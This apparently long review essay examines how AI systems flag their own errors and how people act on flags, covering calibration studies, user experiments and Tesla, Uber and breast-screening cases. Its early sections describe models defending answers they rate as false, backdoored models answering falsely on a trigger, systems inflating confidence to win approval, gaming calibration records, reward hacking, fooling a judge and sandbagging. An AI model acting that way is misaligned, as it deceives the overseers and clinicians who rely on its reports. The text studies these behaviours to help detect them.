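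### Belief and commitment

A model that firmly defends a false answer may still rate that answer as probably wrong. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open language models to rate their belief and commitment with each answer. Belief was how likely the answer was to be correct, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged.

When the researchers told the models to give false answers, the models' average belief in those answers was 5 to 12 percent, and their average commitment was 21 to 52 percent. Telling the models to sound as certain as possible widened the gap between belief and commitment. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B's commitment rose from 44 to 85 percent, while its belief fell from 7 to 5 percent. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they were more inclined to follow the one with higher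 commitment in 78 percent of pairs.

Low belief was therefore a useful signal of deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the tests included instructions to deceive. That figure pools prompts that asked for false answers with prompts that did not, so it may partly reflect the difference between the prompts. Deception also occurred without such instructions, in scenarios where the model faced pressure or conflicting incentives. In those scenarios, the AUROC was up to 0.89, but only 0.72 for GLM-4.7-Flash on one benchmark.

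The low ratings largely persisted when the researchers showed a model its deceptive answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. In that setting, average belief in answers that were deceptive without instruction was 16 to 56 percent, compared with 77 to 81 percent for the other answers. An overseer could use this method through an ordinary chat interface, with no access to the model's internals.

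The signal failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the trigger was a woman's name, average belief in the false answers was 84 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 87 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Belief, commitment and token probabilities did not separate Qwen's false answers from its true ones much better than chance. Such false answers look the same to an overseer as silent errors. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as though they believe the false answers.

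Asad and colleagues excluded ordinary mistakes from their definition of deception, so the AUROCs do not measure how well belief ratings would detect misread images. The models also had nothing to gain from reporting high belief, whereas the agent in the Confidence Game earned its fee through its report. If a hospital sent low-belief answers to a radiologist, and a developer rewarded the model for handling more cases alone, the model could inflate its belief ratings too.

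### Scoring rules for a reporter with a stake

The Brier penalty makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report affects nothing else the reporter cares about. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. If the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he may exaggerate the chance of rain even though doing so worsens his forecasting score.

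*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) applies this problem to AI systems that need approval to act. Under a Brier penalty, overstating confidence by d adds d² to the expected loss. If approval requires 70 percent confidence, a system that is 50 percent sure adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected loss by claiming 70 percent. If approval is worth 0.04 to the system, it gains by claiming 70 percent whenever its true confidence is between 50 and 70 percent. The user then approves tasks she should have done herself.

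If training rewards both accuracy and approval, reporting inflated confidence earns the highest reward, so training can push the model towards doing so. The model would then sound confident without having worked out that inflated reports earn more reward, and without having decided to deceive.

One remedy is to raise the confidence a system must report to win approval. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the right threshold is the one at which a borderline system would lose as much by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. In the example, that threshold is 90 percent, because a system that exaggerates from 70 to 90 percent loses 0.04, which equals the gain from approval. Systems that are at least 70 percent sure then report 90 percent or more, while less confident ones would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain. Many of the reports are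 false, but the user approves the right tasks.

This requires the designer to know what approval is worth to the system, and it leaves little room when safety demands high confidence, because no system can report more than 100 percent. With a true standard of 70 percent, the method works if approval is worth no more than 0.3² = 0.09. With a standard of 95 percent, the limit falls to 0.05² = 0.0025, so the method fails even when approval is worth only a little.

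Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that cancels his interest in the decision. To do this, the mayor would need to know how much the forecaster gains from the banquet. If she knows only roughly, she can limit his exaggeration but not eliminate it. A developer knows what rewards it used in training, but may not know what the trained model has come to pursue.

Lovén and colleagues also suggest training a separate critic to report confidence, rewarded for accuracy and not for approval. The critic must have as much information about the chance of success as the system that acts. If both rely on the same encoding of an image, the critic may miss the same errors even if it has no incentive to lie.

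### Checking reports against outcomes

An overseer can compare a system's confidence with its record, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. A formula from Lovén and colleagues implies that about 600 outcomes are enough to detect a 10-point inflation with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. Detecting a 5-point inflation takes about 2,400. In radiology, each outcome requires a reliable diagnosis from a later test or another reader. The overseer also cannot tell from this comparison whether a system is hiding its doubts or has none.

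A system can improve its measured calibration by misreporting its confidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) explains that, on every measure then known, always reporting the average accuracy produces a lower calibration error than reporting truthfully. Suppose a system reads 100 scans and correctly assigns ten different confidence levels, from 50 to 95 percent, to ten scans each. Chance alone would give it an expected calibration error of about 0.10. If it reported the average of 72.5 percent for every scan, the error would fall to about 0.03, but nobody could tell from its reports which scans were doubtful.

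*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows how a system that makes predictions one after another can improve its calibration record by misreporting its confidence. Suppose it reports 50 percent confidence on 100 answers and 52 turn out to be right. If it then reports 50 percent on four answers it knows are wrong, its record becomes 52 out of 104, which is perfect calibration. Both papers develop measures that reward truthful reports, at least approximately, but a system with a stake in the decision could still gain more from approval than it loses on its score.

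### Rewarding an honest account separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn a second one for admitting it.

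In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all responses, in which case the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it had broken instructions in half its responses, it would have failed to confess about 9 percent of the violations.

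A model could also try to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the truth is usually easier to defend. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a confession that hides the trick also has a 50 percent chance of success, admitting the trick earns more as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. The judge can easily verify the admission because the model can show how it cheated.

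In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after the sentences. Although the same judge also scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that an improved version of the training made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why. They also warn that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked in the confession but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

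Confessions do little to expose errors the model is unaware of. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. A model that sees cysts in healthy kidneys could honestly confess that it had followed every instruction. If it had doubts about the image, it could record them in the section on uncertainties. But the judge might have to examine the scan to assess those doubts, and the judge could misread it too.

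Another approach is to preserve honesty that the model already has. Feng and colleagues penalised their models for drifting from their starting behaviour on failed answers, which made the admission of failures much more consistent between training runs. The smallest models became worse at the task, while a larger one improved slightly.

### From text to images

These experiments tested models on text, arithmetic and puzzles, or told them their chance of success as a number. None measured whether a model conceals doubts about what it sees in an image. Shi and colleagues also limited their survey of 50 deception benchmarks to text-based models.

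Researchers could adapt the Confidence Game by showing scans with different amounts of blur to a vision-language model and varying whether the model earns a fee for handling them alone. If its confidence in the blurred scans rose only when there was a fee, that would be evidence of strategic misreporting. If its confidence was high either way, the cause would more likely be its perception or training.

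How much incentives matter depends on how many of its errors the system suspects. Suppose it misreads 100 scans and doubts 40 of those readings. If it concealed its doubts as often as gpt-oss-120b did on hard tasks, it would flag about 18 of them. Removing the incentive could lead it to flag the other 22, but the 60 errors it never suspected would still go unflagged. The share of unsuspected errors may be large in practice, since the small models that read brain scans were confident in most of their errors even with no fee to gain.

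## User studies of what people do with a flag

A flag leads to a correction only if someone notices it, checks the answer and finds the mistake. Researchers study this step by changing what people see alongside a model's answer and counting how many errors they accept. The most direct test examined both whether the model flagged its errors and whether people acted on the flags.

### A partner that seldom asks

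*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) analyzes recorded games of a two-player puzzle in which people played the helper and GPT-4.1 played the worker. The helper sees a pattern of four blocks and describes each block in words. The worker sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, and has to place the right one. The paper focuses on games in which the helper could not see the worker's board, so a wrong piece went unnoticed unless the worker's message revealed it.

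GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53 percent of 554 placements, but the token probabilities for its choices averaged 97 percent. When asked in a separate request to give a probability for each of the 24 pieces, it gave the piece it had placed 55 percent on average, close to its actual accuracy, and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.65, so wrong placements were not much easier to pick out.

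The models' uncertainty depended more on the helper's words than on the pieces. Replacing exact instructions with vague ones such as "Place the next piece" raised the error rate from 0 to 77 percent, and the models spread their probabilities over more pieces. Adding look-alikes of the right piece while keeping the instruction fixed raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent, but the probabilities spread out only slightly. With the pieces shown as pictures, adding look-alikes changed the models' top choice on 38 percent of turns, usually to one of the look-alikes. The new choice got nearly as high a probability as the old one, so the probabilities gave little warning of these errors.

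Some of the mistakes came from misreading the pictures. When text descriptions replaced the images, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53 to 66 percent and GPT-5's rose from 58 to 72 percent. GPT-5 was slightly less uncertain with the pictures, even though it made more mistakes with them.

Even when the models were unsure, they seldom told the helper. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. GPT-5 targeted its questions somewhat, asking on 22 percent of the turns where the worker in the recorded game had chosen the wrong piece and on 11 percent of those where the worker had chosen the right one.

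### Hedging, and hedging in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded turns to 210 paid participants, who took the helper's role and decided whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions, all with the same placements.

| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted | How confident the worker sounded (0–100) |
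|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 78% | 79% | 86 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 86 |
| The description, with hedges on known errors | 36% | 74% | 59 |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% | 57 |
| The original message and the worker's board | 30% | 65% | 83 |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often, so it did not help them find errors. A description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare the piece described with the one they had in mind. Descriptions could also catch errors that the model does not flag, but the researchers made sure that the descriptions matched the pieces. A model that mistook an anticlockwise spiral for a clockwise one would probably describe it as clockwise, and the helper would have no reason to object.

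The two versions with hedges used the same wording, and the worker came across as about equally doubtful in both. However, the group that saw hedges on known errors accepted fewer wrong placements and more right ones than the other group. The difference must come mainly from where the hedges were, because the two groups should have done about equally well if hedges just made people more careful in general.

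The model's own hedges were placed almost at random. Of the 42 turns they marked, 29 (69 percent) were wrong. Marking turns at random would have given about 64 percent, because the study used early puzzles in which the worker did badly. On those turns, the model's stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5. The result is therefore a good estimate of the effect of uninformative hedging, but it doesn't show how much a model that detects its own errors better could help.

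Compared with the description alone, the model's hedges lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 7 percentage points and of right ones by 18, though neither change was statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a worker that was right 95 percent of the time, they would question about 50 more right placements for each additional error they stopped.

A real system could not reproduce the other version of hedging, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge. They hedged on about half of the errors and on none of the correct placements. Even so, people accepted 34 percent of the wrong placements that carried a hedge, and the improvement over the description alone was only just significant. The participants were also judging recordings, so nobody answered their questions or acted on their instructions, and the study can't show whether they would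 have ended up with the right piece.

### Showing people where to look

A flag can also point to part of an answer. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied people who correct the boxes that a detector draws around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in street photographs. A detector can label a car with high confidence and still draw its box badly, and the ordinary confidence score doesn't reflect that error. The researchers therefore trained a detector to estimate how uncertain each box's position was, and coloured the borders from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

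Sixty people corrected 15 images each with the colours, and another 60 did so without them. Those with the colours were 7.2 percent faster, at 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. Their boxes overlapped the true ones by 89.0 percent on average, compared with 88.3 percent without colours and 86.9 percent for the detector alone. People with the colours therefore improved the detector's boxes by 2.1 points, about one and a half times the 1.4-point improvement without them.

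The evidence for both gains is modest. The time saving was significant in a one-sided test but not in a stricter two-sided one. After controlling for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the improvement in quality remained significant only on the more difficult two thirds of the images. The evidence that people's attention shifted is stronger. Without colours, people were most likely to adjust the detector's high-confidence boxes, but with colours they were more likely to adjust the uncertain ones.

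This design suits errors in the position of a box, but not missed objects, which have no box to colour.

### Confidence in the case at hand

A general statement about reliability does less to direct attention. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to use details such as age, job and education to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most of the participants got advice from an AI that was right in 80 percent of the cases. One group was also told the AI's overall accuracy, another saw its confidence in each answer, and a third saw how often it had been right about similar people.

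| Help | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The overall accuracy is the same for every case, so people can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. The researchers produced the figure for similar cases by training a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes and using it to sort people into groups. For a vision system, the equivalent might be a note that it has misread 30 percent of past scans with metal implants.

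Seeing the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases made people more likely to follow bad advice when that signal was wrong. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was suitably unsure about half of its errors and too confident about the other half. When it was suitably unsure, either signal reduced people's odds of following the bad advice by around 40 percent. When it was too confident, seeing its confidence nearly tripled the odds and seeing its accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled them, compared with seeing only its answer.

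*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article for physicians, describes this result more favourably, calling the figure for similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original data, people who saw that figure did slightly better on those cases than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and they did worse than people who saw neither. The task also involved a table of facts, so it did not test perceptual errors.

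A study with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), provides similar but weak evidence on confidence scores. People avoided 37.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw its probability and 16 percent when they saw a written explanation, but the differences between the types of help narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Learning what a number means

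People can learn to discount a system that always overstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the stated confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time.

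| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant an error | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence c into the person's belief v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

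Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to her surprise at the outcome. When the overconfident AI stated 60 percent confidence, a typical participant at first believed it was about 70 percent likely to be right. By the end, she put the chance at about 32 percent for the same stated confidence. Reversed confidence was harder to learn to use because w had to become negative, and 44 percent of the people in that group never learned.

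These people had an unusually good signal to learn from. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who works with GPT-4.1 on the puzzle could learn that a stated confidence of 97 percent means about 53 percent accuracy, but she would not learn from practice which placements to reject. Feedback is also much slower outside the laboratory. A radiologist may wait months to find out that a scan was misread, or may never find out if nobody checks it.

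### Errors that carry no flag

When some answers are flagged, people may assume the others are safe. The annotators who saw coloured boxes adjusted the blue, low-uncertainty ones less often than those who saw no colours. This saves time if the blue boxes are accurate, but otherwise it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest sending some low-uncertainty boxes for review anyway, which would also show whether the detector had become overconfident.

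The puzzle study has mixed evidence on whether hedging some turns makes people more likely to accept errors in the others. People accepted 62 percent of the errors that the model's own hedges missed, compared with 56 percent for the same turns without any hedges. But when the researchers placed the hedges, people accepted fewer of the unmarked errors, 37 percent instead of 51. The hedges on other turns may have made people more suspicious of the worker in general.

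Unflagged errors can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice.

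False marks on brain scans had a similar effect on inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, they rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experience fully protects against this effect, and the mammography study suggests that it doesn't.

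People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a mistaken first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person.

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 51 percent of the false claims and 40 percent of the omissions, and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. But they changed their own ratings hardly more often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) than when it was right (17 percent).

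### Too many flags

When errors are rare, most flags are false, even with a fairly good detector. Suppose a system misreads 20 of 1,000 scans, and its detector flags 80 percent of the misreadings but also 10 percent of the correct readings. A radiologist reviewing the scans gets 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 86 percent of the flags are false. If she starts dismissing half of all flags without checking the scans, the flags lead to about eight corrections instead of 16.

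Clinicians who get too many alarms may start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), citing reviews from 2012 and 2014, reports that 74 to 99 percent of patient-monitor alarms require no action. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. An override doesn't prove that the alert was false, since a tired clinician may dismiss a correct one. In a ten-week trial at primary care clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found three cases in which a warning from the AI would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or heeded it. Those warnings were about the clinicians' decisions, not the AI's own errors.

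Most experiments on flags are too short to detect such fatigue. The four studies of puzzles, boxes, incomes and dots recruited paid volunteers online for sessions that typically lasted 9 to 24 minutes. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but no participant had spent a month ignoring false alarms or was working with patients waiting. The AI also erred often, in 64 percent of the puzzle placements, half of the dot trials and a fifth of the income cases. A person who checked 40 answers from a system that errs once in 500 would probably see no mistakes and might stop looking for them.

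### When the person is wrong

Flags can send people cases that they can't solve. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave text questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 paid participants. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 38 percent of the time and people 28 percent. Choosing between their answers according to confidence raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3 percent. Perfect choices could have added about 8.9 points, the share of questions that people got right and the model got wrong. Experts might have done better on the difficult questions, but the model's confidence would still have been a poor guide to which questions to send them.

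Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on the low-confidence questions to 38 percent. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the rise was only 5 points and not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that people became better at catching its errors.

Better systems can also leave people with errors that are harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 801 untrained reviewers judged pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers missed under 10 percent of the false matches when the software used a lenient threshold, but more than 20 percent when it used a strict one, which lets through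 only very similar faces. They also missed nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others that were about equally accurate, so a buyer who relies on human checks should test the algorithm and the reviewers together.

The same reviewers rejected a third of the true matches. At these rates, a team that checked 1,000 matches, ten of them false, would catch about eight errors and wrongly reject about 330 true matches. The real rate of wrong rejections should be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the least similar true pairs, counted "not sure" as a rejection, and used three times as many false pairs as true ones. But even if reviewers wrongly rejected only 3 percent of true matches, they would introduce about 30 errors while removing eight.

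People can also overrule a system that is both confident and right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether a statement was deceptive. Those who received advice from a model that was 89 percent accurate did worse than the model alone, although they could see its accuracy and confidence.

A system could limit the damage by treating a correction as evidence that might be wrong. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied image classifiers that first identify features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and let a person correct them. These classifiers usually assume that the person is certain and right. According to the University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, performance fell quickly when real people replaced simulated ones. Training the classifiers on labels that recorded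 people's doubts made them better at handling uncertain corrections. A person could then say that a wing is probably red but possibly orange, and the classifier would not have to treat "red" as a fact.

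## Records from deployed systems

Drivers and radiologists, unlike most participants in user studies, may work for months with a system that is usually right, and an error they miss can kill someone. Accident investigations and screening programmes provide some evidence of how flags work in those conditions.

### Tesla's warning that the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can hide the road from a camera, so Tesla added software to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calls this software the degradation detection system.

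This self-flagging is coarse, because a warning alerts the driver that FSD may be missing things but doesn't identify which car or pedestrian it has missed. FSD also relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, so it has little to check them against and presumably has to judge the quality of the images from the images themselves.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four FSD crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of which killed a person.

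In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception system and the software meant to flag its errors had therefore failed together, which can happen when both depend on the same sensor.

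An alert just before impact is little better than none. A car going 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres per second. A driver who takes two seconds to look up and brake covers 58 metres before the car starts to slow, and a hard stop takes about another 60 metres. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking, the driver would need the warning about four seconds before the car would hit it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, which implies that it would not have affected the other six. In those three, the effect may have been only an earlier warning. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and updated systems.

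Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In the document closing the first phase of its investigation, NHTSA mentions this claim but does not assess it. Even if the claim is true, removing glare would not let a camera see through fog or dust.

### The alert threshold and the driver

In July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks what level of confidence triggers each alert, how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asks how often in Tesla's tests the system gave a correct alarm, gave a false alarm, missed a case, or correctly gave no alarm. These four counts would show how well the system distinguishes good visibility from bad.

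Some of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false ones. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes false alerts less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook real ones. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. It also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

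Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's findings, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla says the driver remains responsible. Its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that low visibility can "significantly degrade performance" and tells drivers to pay attention at all times. But NHTSA's letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road in fog and so depends more on the car's warning.

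Some drivers may be asleep when a warning appears, and a yellow message without a chime would be unlikely to wake them. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that a member of Congress wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to submit eight of them, including those on alert thresholds and false detections. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way. By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the case.

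### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. That was early enough to stop. The car was more than 100 metres away, travelling at up to 45 miles per hour, and a hard stop from that speed takes about three seconds and 29 metres.

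According to the press report *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Know Pedestrians Could Jaywalk*, the system switched several times between classifying a woman crossing the road as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. This was misspecification, since the right answer was not among the possibilities the system considered.

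An object label that keeps changing is a sign of perceptual error, like a model's inconsistent answers to a repeated question. Uber's software was not designed to use this sign. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Whenever the label was "other", it assumed she was standing still. The system's uncertainty therefore made it less able to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

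The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent hard braking for false alarms. When the delay ended, only 0.2 seconds remained. The design did not permit emergency braking just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to take over.

The car's operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked recordings of the remaining operators. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system could have provided a separate check, but it was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's system.

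Better uncertainty estimates might help Tesla's detector if it fails to detect that the cameras are blinded. They would have helped less in Tempe, where the object's changing labels were already evidence that the software could not classify it reliably. Uber could have programmed the car to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to slow down while the label was unstable, but the car would then have slowed for some harmless objects.

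### Breast screening

Radiologists have more time than drivers to act on a flag, and later tests can often show whether the radiologist was right. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) tested a form of deferral on past mammograms. The software decided the cases in which it was confident, whether they looked normal or highly suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist.

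The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. In the simulation, the software and a radiologist together found a share of cancers 2.6 percentage points higher than a radiologist alone, and correctly cleared a share of healthy women 1 point higher. The software handled 63 percent of the examinations by itself. Its confidence was therefore good enough to pick out cases it could read well.

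*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger study of related software, known as PRAIM, which analysed examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German screening programme. The software came from Vara, which also employed some of the researchers. In the programme, two radiologists normally read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

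The software supported the radiologists in two ways:

- It tagged examinations as "normal" if it considered them very unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists still read them.
- If it considered an examination highly suspicious but the radiologist judged it normal, it showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

In the group read with AI support, the software tagged 59 percent of examinations as normal and rated 1.5 percent highly suspicious. It left the other 39 percent unclassified, so radiologists read those without its advice.

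After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. Without the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8 percent. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often for examinations that the software tagged as normal. Those examinations are less likely to contain cancer, so the unadjusted comparison was biased against the AI.

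More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the patient. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8 percent and could have been due to chance.

Most of the extra detection probably came from the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated total gain of 1.0, although the second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway. But the safety net flagged possible errors by the radiologist when the software had high confidence in its own reading, so it is not an example of self-flagging.

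The "normal" tag is better evidence about deferral because it identifies the cases the software could handle alone. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations.

| Change from reading without AI | Radiologists read every examination | Software clears the "normal" ones alone (simulated) |
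|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Women recalled | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Cases sent to a conference | +1.4% | −19.4% |
| Biopsies | +8.2% | +5.8% |

The main gains from confidence-based referral would therefore be less work for radiologists and fewer unnecessary recalls. In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If none of these women had been recalled, about 94 healthy women would have avoided a recall for each cancer missed.

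Those 20 cancers were silent errors by the software, and the true number is probably higher because a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would not appear in the screening results. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at examinations tagged as normal. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 such examinations when they could see the tag, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where they could not. This is only weak evidence that they were less careful, because the numbers are small and radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of tagged women when they could see the tag.

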